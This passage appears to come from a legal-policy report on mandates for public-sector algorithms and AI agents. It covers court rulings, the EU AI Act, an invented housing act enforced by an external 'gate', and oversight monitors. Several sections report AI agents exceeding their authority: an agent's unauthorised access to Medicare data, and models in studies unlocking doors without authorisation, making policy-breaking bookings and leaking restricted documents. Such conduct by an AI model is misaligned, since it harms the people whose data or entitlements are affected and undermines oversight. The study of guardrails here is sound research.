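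The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the legislation violated Article 8 and had no binding effect. The judges thought the purpose clause was specific enough, but they objected to what the legislation let officials do for that purpose. Its list of 17 categories of data was exhaustive, yet the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that did not qualify. Like the rubber company's thirty objects, the list was detailed but excluded little.

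The legislation also did not disclose how the risk model worked. The state told the court that each indicator carried points and that a case scoring above a cut-off became a potential hit. It called this a simple decision tree, but kept the indicators secret so that people could not adjust their behaviour to avoid them. The judges therefore could not check the description. They accepted that the government was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation would have allowed it. They also saw a risk of bias that outsiders could not assess, particularly as the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

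No independent body reviewed a project before it started. Each agency decided whether its own files were necessary, and no one had to consider the effect of combining all the agencies' files. An advisory group looked at requests, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice did not bind the minister.

The judges did not rule out linking files or using risk profiles. A lawful version would need to give some insight into the indicators and the model, or make up for the secrecy with other safeguards. It would also need an independent review of each project as a whole. The state's case for secrecy has some force, since publishing the indicators would help people who commit fraud. That is a reason to keep the list from the public, but an independent reviewer could still examine it in confidence.

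The Hague District Court left open whether the legislation was clear enough to count as "law" under Article 8. It decided the case on the balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, so the ruling supports a duty of precision only indirectly.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

In one case in England and Wales, the quality of the law did decide the outcome. Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions at large public events. Cameras captured the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. An officer checked each possible match before colleagues approached anyone. The system may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to the police. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that the cameras had captured his face twice in Cardiff,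 once in a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered the police's use of facial recognition, which no statute specifically covered. The force relied on data protection legislation, a government code of practice on surveillance cameras and its own policies. The court held that these were not enough, because they left individual officers to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

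The force's privacy assessment allowed watchlists to include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought the last category, which another of the force's documents did not mention, could cover anyone who interested the police. On where the cameras could be used, the force could offer little more than a sentence reporting that it had used them at all kinds of events, from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges objected that this record of past use did not set out what the police were allowed to do. A real limit might require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there. The judges also wanted the immediate deletion of unmatched faces to be a requirement, because the force's policy only described it as a feature.

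The more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law must be. The judges placed facial recognition between keeping a person's DNA, which needs detailed rules, and keeping written notes of who attended a protest. The technology was new and automatic, and it processed sensitive data about a great many people whom the police had no reason to suspect.

The judges rejected a separate argument that the police had used the cameras disproportionately, since the effect on Bridges was negligible. A public body can therefore act unlawfully because no adequate rule governed what it did, even when it did little harm to the person who sues.

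The force did not need an act of Parliament to put this right, because the Court of Appeal accepted that published local policies can count as law for this purpose. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police in England and Wales, issued national guidance telling forces to publish their criteria for watchlists and locations. The disadvantage of relying on local policies is that a force can loosen the limits it has set for itself. The argument over whether such policies are tight enough has continued. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework, and in January 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to the London force's policy. The claimants argued that officers still had too much choice over where to use the cameras.

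### Passenger data and "pre-determined" criteria

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software checks the data against databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but read it very narrowly.

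One vague phrase allowed comparison with "relevant databases". Read broadly, the phrase could have covered intelligence agencies' files, which the unit could have mined to build a profile of anyone who booked a flight. The judges held that the unit may use only databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert.

The judges also held that the word "pre-determined" in the directive rules out systems that can change the assessment process, its criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". Suppose officers decide to flag passengers who pay in cash the day before departure and fly home within hours. The officers can explain why the software flagged someone, and the passenger can dispute it. A self-learning system might start from the same criteria but, after six months of results, give most weight to the airport of departure, although nobody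 had decided that it should. If nobody can tell why the system flagged a passenger, it is hard for an officer to check the match or for the passenger to challenge it in court.

The ruling's implications are less clear for a model that developers train once and then freeze. The unit could argue that such a model's criteria are pre-determined because they do not change during use. But the judges' concern about opacity applies equally to a frozen neural network. A unit that wants to be safe should probably use criteria that an officer could write down.

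Although the criteria are pre-determined, the unit must review them regularly and update them as circumstances change, partly to reduce the number of innocent people flagged. It must take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt. It may not use criteria that disadvantage people because of, for instance, their religion or ethnic origin, even if the wording is neutral.

### Police data analysis in Germany

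The German states of Hesse and Hamburg passed laws that let their police combine separate databases and analyse them automatically. Hesse had bought Gotham, a program made by the American company Palantir, and its police used the resulting platform thousands of times a year. Hamburg had not yet used its power. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court held in *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* that the parts of both laws that dealt with preventing crimes were unconstitutional.

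Neither law effectively limited which data the police could use or how they could analyze it. With one click, officers could have built a profile of someone whose name was in the files for an innocent reason. Yet the police could run an analysis without an "identifiable danger", meaning facts that point to a specific threat.

The judges assessed what the two states' laws permitted, even though the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist and Hesse's police followed a narrower practice of their own. *Artificial intelligence in court*, from bidt, explains that Hesse was using only an algorithm, but the wording of its law also covered AI, so the judges set their standards on the assumption that the police would use AI. Hamburg had tried to exclude the most intrusive methods by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the judges thought this did not make the limit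 clear.

Judging a law by what it permits is the right approach for software, because a supplier can replace a model with a much more powerful one in an afternoon. If a law is harmless only because today's product is weak, the police can use a stronger version without new permission.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that if a legislature leaves the data and methods open, the police may run an analysis only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. The legislature can set a lower threshold if it restricts the data and methods. If the law confines the software to finding what officers could realistically have found without it, though more slowly, it may be enough to respect the purposes for which the police collected the data. The legislature must set the basic limits itself but can leave the details to the authorities, provided they write general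 rules, document them and publish them.

The judges voided Hamburg's provision at once but let Hesse's continue until the end of September 2023 under conditions they wrote themselves. For example, officers had to justify each analysis in writing and could not use information from undercover investigators.

Bäuerle (2026) reports in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that federal and state legislatures have since passed or proposed a series of new laws on police data analysis. By September 2026, two of them faced constitutional complaints. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil rights organisation, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law that discusses at length whether the law's terms are definite and clear. Hesse's revised law is also before the Constitutional Court, and the Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, sent the judges an assessment by Kurz, Leibfarth and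 Marx (2026), *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*. It raises much the same problems as in 2023, including open-ended methods and vague wording.

Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the options the judges gave them, especially the option to limit which databases the police may include. One likely reason is that police forces value these platforms for searching everything, so excluding a database removes some of what the police paid for. The federal government has meanwhile drafted similar powers for criminal investigations. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the draft for setting its thresholds too low and not requiring a judge's approval.

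### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The police analysis tools also regularly count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*. The act, passed in 2024, places different duties on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Many of these duties depend on the system's "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends for the system, including its context and conditions, as described in the system's instructions, sales material and technical documents.

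A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes assessing whether people qualify for public benefits, with some exceptions for minor tasks. The provider must manage the risks, document the system and assess whether it complies with the act before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system.

A deployer that changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. Suppose a council buys a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection and later uses it to assess who qualifies for housing benefit. The new use makes the system high-risk, so the council takes on the provider's duties, including the compliance assessment. The same happens if a deployer gives a high-risk system a high-risk purpose other than the one its provider assessed. If the council only extends the chatbot to questions about library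 opening hours, the act does not treat the council as a provider of a high-risk system.

This resembles an ultra vires rule but cannot replace one, because the provider writes the intended purpose, and a software company can draft it as broadly as the rubber company did. Robodebt would also still have been unlawful if a supplier had sold the software for averaging incomes. In *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, Pavlidis and Kastanas (2025) examine the act alongside the older administrative law on discretion, giving reasons and proportionality, and propose further safeguards for public bodies.

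The act's original timetable applied most of the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 start date, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing. So for some time, a public body's own written mandate may restrict a change of purpose more than the act does.

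### What a written mandate should contain

No court has required a public body to put every limit on a system into one document, but together the judgments and the failures in Australia and the United States suggest eight things to write down. The table applies them to an AI agent that answers questions about housing benefit for an imaginary council.

| Item | Wording that excludes very little | Wording that the agent could breach |
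|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the benefits service | Answer claimants' questions about their own housing benefit |
| Responsible official | The digital team | The head of benefits |
| Decisions and actions | Support casework | Read a file and send an answer, but never change, suspend or refuse a claim |
| Data | Relevant council records | The housing benefit file of the person asking |
| Method | AI tools | A named version of a language model, with no risk scores and no learning from conversations |
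| People affected | Residents | People with a current claim who contact the council |
| Reserved for humans | Complex cases | Suspected overpayments, reports of hardship and all appeals |
| Expiry | Until replaced | 31 March 2028, unless the council renews it |

The purpose should come first because the other items depend on it, but it is not enough on its own, since SyRI had an acceptable purpose clause and still failed. The limits on people come from the South Wales case, where the police also needed a rule about places, so a mandate for cameras or drones should include one. The German and EU judgments both require limits on data and methods.

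Naming an official by position follows the Australian drafting guidance and gives staff who notice a problem someone to tell. The list of actions matters most for agents, because an agent's login may allow far more than its task requires. Writing "never suspend a claim" establishes in advance that an agent has no permission to suspend one, although it does not stop the agent from doing so.

A mandate should reserve for humans every decision that the law gives to a person and every decision that requires weighing individual circumstances. In the passenger data case, a person must review each match before the unit passes it on. A mandate should also state which questions the human must answer, because officials in Australia's compliance system answered only one of two questions. Giving the mandate an expiry date forces somebody to review these terms again.

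Each item must also lie within the council's own powers. The statute should fix the purpose, the kinds of data and the kinds of decision, because these largely determine how far the system intrudes on people's lives. The council can put the model version and other technical details in published rules.

### Do precise rules become outdated?

The main objection to precision is that technology and circumstances change faster than legislatures can act. Lord Sumption made a related point in a 2015 UK Supreme Court case about police records of a peace campaigner. He wrote that the "infinite variety of situations" makes complete codification impossible, and that the law need only lay down principles that people can apply predictably. The judges in the South Wales case cited this passage and still ruled against the police. A police force can decide what kinds of people it is looking for without listing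 every situation in which facial recognition might be useful.

Precision has drawbacks. Fulham's council could not run a laundry because its statute allowed only wash-houses. In Australia, the compliance system kept following detailed business rules after Parliament had changed the law they were based on. Officials with detailed rules may also be tempted to treat anything the rules don't mention as permitted.

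A rule that names a version of a language model may be out of date within months. Legislatures can avoid much of this problem by writing statutes about data, actions and effects on people, and leaving the technical details to published rules that officials can amend quickly. For example, a statute could let the system read only the file of the person asking. That limit does not depend on the technology, so it will make as much sense in ten years as it does now.

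That brings back the difficulty with company objects, because a body that can amend its own rules can gradually remove its own limits. One solution would be to let the council narrow its agent's mandate at once, but require approval from outside the project before it gave the agent more data, more powers or more people to deal with. This would delay some useful improvements, which seems acceptable when the change affects people's money or privacy. A council could exempt trivial changes such as a new greeting.

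Vague rules also become outdated, but this is harder to notice. If a council authorises "AI tools" to "support casework", in three years those words will cover a far more capable system than the councillors had in mind, and nobody will have to ask them whether they still agree.

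## Can a legal mandate be turned into technical limits?

Writing a limit into an AI agent's mandate does not stop the agent from crossing it, and agents have already gone beyond their authorised tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that in October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee opened its advice to the prime minister by citing an AI agent's unauthorised access to data in Medicare, the public health insurance system.

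To make a limit hold, the public body has to build it into the systems around the agent, so that a forbidden action fails when the agent tries it. The more the law relies on facts that a computer can look up, the more of it can be enforced this way.

### An invented housing act

Suppose a legislature passes a short act on help with rent, and a council uses an AI agent to handle the claims. The act has eight clauses:

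1. The council may use a claimant's information only to decide that person's claim.
2. A computer system may ask a claimant for a tenancy agreement, payslips and proof of rent.
3. A tenant in the council's area is entitled to support if they had an income below £1,800 in the previous calendar month and claim within 28 days of the rent falling due. The system may approve such a claim.
4. The council pays half the rent due, up to £400.
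5. An official may accept a late claim if the tenant had a reasonable excuse.
6. Only an official may refuse a claim.
7. The council must record every decision and the reasons for it.
8. The system's authority ends on 31 March 2028.

The agent is a language model that reads messages and documents and proposes actions. An ordinary program, called the gate, sits between the agent and the council's records. It checks each proposed action, then either carries it out or returns an error with a reason. Council staff turn the clauses into settings on the gate, the payment system and the agent's account.

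| Clause | Control | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data access | The agent can open only the file of the person whose claim it is handling |
| 2 | Permitted actions | The agent can request three types of document and no others |
| 3 | Permitted actions | "Approve" works only if the facts on file meet every condition |
| 4 | Spending limit | The payment system calculates half the rent, and rejects anything above £400 or a second payment for the same rent |
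| 5 | Mandatory referral | Every claim made after day 28 goes to an official |
| 6 | Permitted actions | The agent's account has no "refuse" function |
| 7 | Log entry | The gate records the time, the facts, the version of the rule and the result, and pays nothing if it cannot write the entry |
| 8 | Credential expiry | The agent's login stops working at the end of 31 March 2028 |

Clause 6 is the easiest to enforce because the council only has to leave out a function. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, has the same limit. The system may queue cases for a person to review, but "may not reject anyone on its own".

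The expiry date needs more care, since a login that lasts until 2028 will still work next week even if the council has withdrawn the authority by then. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, use leases for this in a system for smart-home devices. A lease names who issued the authority, who holds it and which action it covers, and it expires automatically. The council could issue its agent a new lease every morning and stop after the final date.

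### Three claims

Ana's £700 rent was due on 1 May. She claims on 10 May and sends payslips showing that she earned £1,500 in April. The agent proposes to approve the claim. The gate confirms that she rents in the area, claimed nine days after the rent was due and earned less than £1,800, so it approves the claim, pays £350 and logs the facts.

Ben claims in the same week, but he earned £2,100 in April. The agent concludes that he is not entitled to support and tries to record a refusal. The gate blocks the refusal and returns clause 6 as the reason, so the agent has to pass the file to an official. The council also has to restrict what the agent can write to Ben. If a message tells him that he does not qualify, he may give up just as if an official had refused him, and *Pintarich* showed how much trouble a letter can cause when no official reads it before it is sent. Approved templates would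 prevent most of these problems.

Carla's rent also fell due on 1 May, but she claims on 15 June, 45 days later, and explains that she was in hospital. Under clause 5 her excuse must be "reasonable", and the act gives that judgment to an official. The gate therefore puts her claim in the official's queue with the hospital letter attached, even though her excuse sounds good and the agent might well judge it correctly.

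These results are lawful only if the gate has the right facts. If Ana's payslips show £2,500 and the agent reports £1,500, the gate will approve a claim that fails clause 3. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from database results and the customer's own messages, never from the agent's statements. For a benefit, relying on the claimant's messages is too lax, because the claimant has a stake in the outcome. The design also doesn't help with payslips, which a person or system must read before the gate can use the figures.

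*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes using a language model to extract the facts of a benefit claim and a separate statistical model, built around the conditions in the statute, to calculate how likely the claim is to meet each one. An auditor can then see which condition decided the case. The council would still have to choose how uncertain a result must be before an official reads the payslip.

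### Legislation as code

A programmer can code Clause 3 in a few minutes, but real benefit law has hundreds of conditions and exceptions. Researchers have worked on turning law into code since at least 1986, when Sergot and Kowalski showed that the British Nationality Act could run as a logic program. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) traces the field from that program to rules written by language models.

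OpenFisca and Catala are two of the main tools for writing legal rules as code. OpenFisca is an open-source platform that stores coded rules and calculates a result when another program sends it the facts of a case. Catala is a programming language made for legislation, which Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented in *Catala* (2021). Catala programmers put each piece of code beside the statutory text it implements so a lawyer can compare them.

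Catala uses default logic, in which a general rule applies unless an exception does. For the housing act, a programmer would code "half the rent" as the general rule and the £400 maximum as an exception. If the legislature later raised the maximum to £600 for families with three children, the programmer could add another exception beside the new clause without changing the old code. In most languages, the programmer would have to work the new case into the existing conditions, which makes it easier to introduce an error.

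Coding a law twice can also expose mistakes. Catala's version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026).

The French tax administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law, and New South Wales coded a regulation on community gaming in 2020. But Blycha and colleagues find that most such work is still at the pilot stage and focuses on prescriptive rules, such as eligibility and tax calculations. One obstacle has been that statutes had to be translated by hand, which *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) calls a constraining assumption. That paper also reports a sharp improvement in larger models' ability to do the translation, so writing the code will probably soon be easy, though somebody will still have to check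 it.

A system that applies coded law must also keep track of dates. The languages that security engineers use for access rules, such as Cedar, apply the current rule, but a legal decision may depend on the rule in force at an earlier date, such as when rent fell due. Blycha and colleagues therefore want each record to contain the date a provision applied and the version the system used. If Australia's compliance system had logged both, anyone comparing them with the statute book could have seen that the system was applying a version Parliament had replaced.

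### Why the checks belong outside the model

The council could put the whole act in the agent's instructions instead of using a gate. Zhan and colleagues tested a similar approach on language models that controlled the front door of a simulated home. The models were supposed to unlock the door only if the home's records met seven conditions.

The models carried out 87% of unauthorised requests when given no rule, and still carried out 25% when the researchers wrote out all seven conditions and supplied a tool for checking them. A second language model used as a checker let through 18% of unauthorised requests and, in the worst case, wrongly refused 40% of legitimate ones. The models were especially unreliable on near misses, such as a sensor reading that had expired a second or two earlier.

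Across five such policies, a coded guard that applied the conditions exactly blocked all 682 violations and admitted all 150 authorised requests. The researchers generated the requests from the same conditions they had coded, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also reports no false refusals in a simulation. It attributes this to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and predicts some false refusals in real use. Still, ordinary code applies a condition such as "28 days" correctly every time, as a benefits system should.

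### Tests on working agents

Customer service simulations come closer to the council's situation, because the agent has to finish a task as well as obey rules. In one widely used simulation, an agent deals with an airline's customers under a written policy. The booking system will carry out a change the policy forbids if the agent requests it in the correct format.

Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the airline's policy into rules for a gate, then used ordinary software to remove faulty rules. The gate reduced the share of the agent's changes to records that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a similar simulation of a shop, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and about half of the remaining violations involved two clauses that the gate had no rule for.

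The agents could still do useful work with the gate in place. The airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed more of its tasks, 47.6% with the gate against 39.2% without it, because forbidden changes had been spoiling the results. That gain was statistically clear only when the researchers measured success over repeated attempts. The shop agent completed about as many tasks as before.

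In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four gates by hand for the same airline, which raised the success rate of a small, older model from 29.6% to 42.0%. They then checked gates against the correct solution to each task. The cancellation gate was right about all 161 actions it blocked, but the baggage gate blocked 42 and was wrong about 40 of them. Anyone who looked only at the overall success rate would have kept both. A housing gate as bad as the baggage one would leave people waiting for money they were entitled to, so the council needs to know how often each gate is wrong.

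General-purpose rules produce many false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded agent runs against five rules such as "no payment without earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of the runs in which an attacker had successfully misused the agent, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

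The main cause was poor records. The logs rarely showed approvals and never showed times, so the software could detect that a payment had happened but not whether anyone had agreed to it. Kekatos and colleagues consider such rules suitable for choosing cases for human review but not for blocking, and propose a log format with twelve fields. The council therefore needs the log entry under clause 7 both as evidence for later and so that the gate can check whether an official has already accepted Carla's excuse.

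An agent may retry an action after it has been blocked. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports that agents repeated a blocked call in fewer than 1.1% of cases when the rule concerned the order or number of steps. But in one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which never finished. The council should send a claim to an official after a set number of blocked attempts, perhaps two.

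The gate can also fail. Reddy and colleagues let an action proceed if the gate crashed, while Zhan and colleagues' guard refuses whenever a fact is missing. Neither default suits a benefit, because the first could lead to payments the act does not allow, and the second could leave a tenant with nothing although no official has refused the claim. When the gate fails, claims should go to a person for a decision.

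### Vague words

Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can decide from the proposed action and the current records, which excludes rules that need legal interpretation or human judgment. The gate can handle "reasonable excuse" in the housing act only because the question arises on a fixed day, so the software can count 28 days without interpreting the phrase.

If clause 2 had allowed the system to request any document it "reasonably needs", there would be no such trigger. Every request would raise the question of whether the document was reasonably needed, and sending them all to an official would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The council could instead publish a list of documents and let the agent request only those. This is safe if the list is narrow and officials can ask for other documents.

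Replacing the word in clause 5 with a number would be riskier. If the gate rejected every excuse for a delay of more than 60 days, for example, the council would be fettering a discretion that the act gives its officials, even if the gate counted the days accurately.

Words that look precise can also be hard to code consistently. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes how legally trained people who coded the Australian Copyright Act produced different versions unless they first agreed on what key terms meant.

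The airline results depend on a choice of this kind. The policy required the customer's confirmation before a change, and Yu and colleagues counted each "yes" as covering only one change. If a "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the violation rate without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

### Conflicting rules

Rules can also block each other, or prevent their own conditions from being met. In the shop simulation, an instruction to authenticate the customer before any action became a rule that blocked every action until authentication was complete. The rule also blocked the two searches used to authenticate the customer, so no conversation could have got past that point.

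Yu and colleagues' software found structural faults in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the proposed shop rules, and repaired or rejected them. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work. The software checks each rule separately, so it can miss two rules that block each other.

The compiler reversed another rule. A telephone company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successfully completed tasks. Before launch, the council could similarly run last year's claims through the gate and review any rule that stops many claims officials had approved.

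Software cannot settle legal conflicts between rules by itself. Suppose the council's finance rules require a manager's signature on every payment, while the housing act lets the system approve claims alone. Access rules often let a prohibition override a permission, and a gate that did so would block Ana's payment. But a lawyer would probably conclude that the council may not add a condition to an entitlement that the act grants. Someone with legal authority has to decide which rule prevails before a programmer puts them in order.

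### Lawful steps, unlawful result

An agent can act unlawfully by combining steps that are each permitted. Suppose the agent may read Carla's hospital letter to prepare her file for the official, and may write to her landlord to confirm the rent. If it mentions her hospital stay to the landlord, it has used her information for something other than deciding her claim, which breaks clause 1. A gate that only checks whether each step is permitted will allow both.

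Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five language models on office tasks. In one, the model reads a document meant for partners and a confidential financial report, then emails a summary of both to an outsider. The models could not see which documents were restricted, and they broke the rules in 95.3% of the risky cases. Adding general rules to their instructions reduced this to 40.7%.

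The researchers also built a checker and gave it the status of every document and person. Before an email goes out, the checker works out what information would reach whom and compares the result with the rules. It classified 93% of 599 runs correctly, with five false alarms, but missed 37 of the 304 violations.

The conditions were favourable because the researchers had given the checker a complete map of an invented organisation, whereas few councils have labelled every document they hold. A simpler control would be to give the agent a form letter to landlords with blanks for only the address and the rent. The agent would lose some flexibility, but the letter would have no blank for the hospital stay.

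### A wrong reading, coded faithfully

Clause 3 of the housing act contains a drafting mistake that doesn't show in the gate's settings. It refers to income in "the previous calendar month", which could mean the month before the claim or the month before the rent fell due. For Ana, both are April. But if Dev's rent falls due on 20 April and he claims on 5 May, the first reading uses his April income and the second uses his March income. He earned £2,000 in March and £900 in April, so he qualifies only on the first reading.

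If the programmer chooses the first reading and a court later prefers the second, every payment to someone in Dev's position will have been unlawful, even though the gate approved each one and logged it as compliant. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based gate, warns that deterministic decisions can still be wrong.

Testing may not reveal such a mistake if the testers share it. The airline's policy stopped customers from modifying the cheapest tickets but let them upgrade the cabin on the same flights. Yu and colleagues' gate wrongly refused some of these upgrades. They had written a separate set of rules by hand to check the gate, but it agreed with all 228 refusals they compared because it contained the same misreading. They found the error when they had another language model read the full policy and then compared its objections with the booking records.

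*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* observes that earlier researchers mostly compared coded law with the government's own code, a calculator or another coded version, and argues for using independent records of real outcomes. For a benefit, tribunal decisions would be a good source. In Robodebt's case, Terry Carney's rulings would have contradicted the scheme at once. A new act has no rulings yet, so the council's lawyers should decide what "previous" means before anyone writes code, and include their reasons in the published rules, where a claimant can challenge them.

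### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Even a faultless gate shows only that the council's software permitted an action. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed by Blycha and colleagues, starts from this problem. They argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave the permission had the authority to give it. For example, a security policy that lists approved suppliers will treat an order above the agent's spending limit the same as one within it.

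Public law supports this claim whether or not AULA works. DOGE was technically able to email notices cancelling humanities grants, but the judge held that it had no power to cancel them. If the housing act's authority ends in March 2028 and a technician renews the agent's login in April, the agent will be able to approve claims, but its approvals will be ultra vires.

The proposal itself goes much further, with an independent registry that would record each AI system and link it to a legally responsible person. "Smart legal instruments", which combine ordinary legal text with code, would set out what the system may do. Before each act, a component outside the agent would check it against these instruments, then allow it, deny it, escalate it to a person or forward it to the service that keeps the system's legal record. An agent could never delegate more authority than it had, and revoking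 its authority would also revoke any it had delegated.

AULA's approach to vague law is sensible. The provision keeps its text and ordinary legal meaning, and drafters add code only for conduct that the system must require or prevent. Clause 5 would remain a sentence about reasonable excuses, and its code would do nothing except refer late claims.

Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question. A simulation comparing agents under AULA with agents under existing controls is running at a supercomputing facility, but they have no results to report yet. They also acknowledge that badly drafted instruments could cause more harm than they prevent.

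The closest evidence cited is a test of the Flinders Harness, a layer of fixed rules around language models that give public-sector advice. The harness improved all four models in the test, which had about 12,600 scored responses in South Australia and Victoria. Like the airline tests, this result supports putting rules outside the model, but the test did not cover a registry or legal instruments.

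A registry would probably add little for the council's own agent, because the council is already responsible for the agent and controls the records it uses. A registry could be more useful if Carla's own agent filed the claim while she was in hospital. The council could check that agent's login, but this would not show that Carla had authorised it to claim for her.

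## Who notices when a system goes beyond its mandate?

The council's gate stops only the breaches its programmers foresaw. If they misread the act, or if staff later connect a new database, somebody has to notice. Legislatures have long had the same problem with the agencies they create, and political scientists wrote about it well before governments used AI.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise American agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators and their staff routinely inspect a sample of an agency's work, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine the agency's decisions and complain about them, and acts when they do.

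McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress rarely patrolled because it sensibly preferred alarms, though other scholars had concluded that it neglected oversight. Legislators who patrol spend most of their time on lawful decisions and miss any violation outside their sample, whereas a complaint leads them straight to a decision that somebody objects to. The people who complain also do much of the oversight work, and legislators get the credit for helping them.

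In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained how a legislature can use procedures to detect an agency's departure from its mandate early. An agency knows more about its work than the legislature does, and a new policy may be hard to reverse once people depend on it. If an agency has to announce a plan, invite comments and answer them on a public record, the groups that stand to lose will hear of it in time to object. The choice of procedure also determines who gets a hearing, so a legislature can use it to favour some groups over others.

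Software makes patrols, or routine inspections, more useful than they were in 1984. An inspector can read a rule in a program and learn how it applies to everyone, whereas one official's file covers only one case. Alarms, or complaints from the people affected, have become less dependable because they rely on those people knowing what happened to them.

### Why the alarm may not ring

Most of the 500,000 people whose faces the South Wales cameras may have scanned never knew, so they could not complain. The Dutch SyRI legislation did not require officials to tell people that the system had produced a risk report about them. The holders of the cancelled humanities grants knew they had lost their money, but they learned about the use of ChatGPT only through a court order. A person who received a Robodebt bill could see the amount, but would not recognise the legal error without knowing about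 the averaging.

People also rarely complain about mistakes in their own favour. If the council's agent approved claims that the housing act does not allow, the tenants who benefited would have little reason to report it.

Even when people complain, an agency can settle each complaint separately and leave the system running, as the Australian government did for years with Robodebt. Unless somebody sorts the complaints by cause, those about the same fault can look like unrelated personal disputes.

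### Six kinds of monitor

Governments have therefore added other ways of detecting problems, which differ in what they reveal and in the power behind them.

| Monitor | What it can reveal | How often | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Whatever the agency declares | Yearly, or when the agency updates an entry | Nothing by itself |
| Impact assessment | The planned system and its expected effects | Before launch, and sometimes after a major change | A delay, if the launch needs approval |
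| Auditor | Files, controls and samples of decisions | Every few years at best for any one system | Access to documents, but rarely a change to the system |
| Ombudsman | The records behind a complaint or a suspected pattern | After complaints, or on the ombudsman's own initiative | Answers and documents, but not compliance with recommendations |
| Data protection authority | How a system uses personal data | After complaints, or on the authority's own initiative | In Europe, fines and orders to stop |
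| Log | Each decision, if somebody designed the log for that purpose | Continuously | Nothing until somebody reads it |

### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe a tool, its purpose, its data and people's role in the decision. Government policy has required central government departments to use it since February 2024, but the law does not. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly.

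The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the website held only 33 records in January 2025. Two months later, the benefits department alone had 38 active automations. Some of those automations may fall outside the standard, but 33 records are very unlikely to have covered the whole of central government.

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022 but did not require organisations to use it. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations which AI systems they used or were trying out. They listed 433 systems, and only about 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

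The 5% figure is more informative than the British figure of 33 because the auditors asked the organisations directly, which gave them a total to compare the register with. Without a separate count, the length of a register is little evidence of compliance.

### The American inventory

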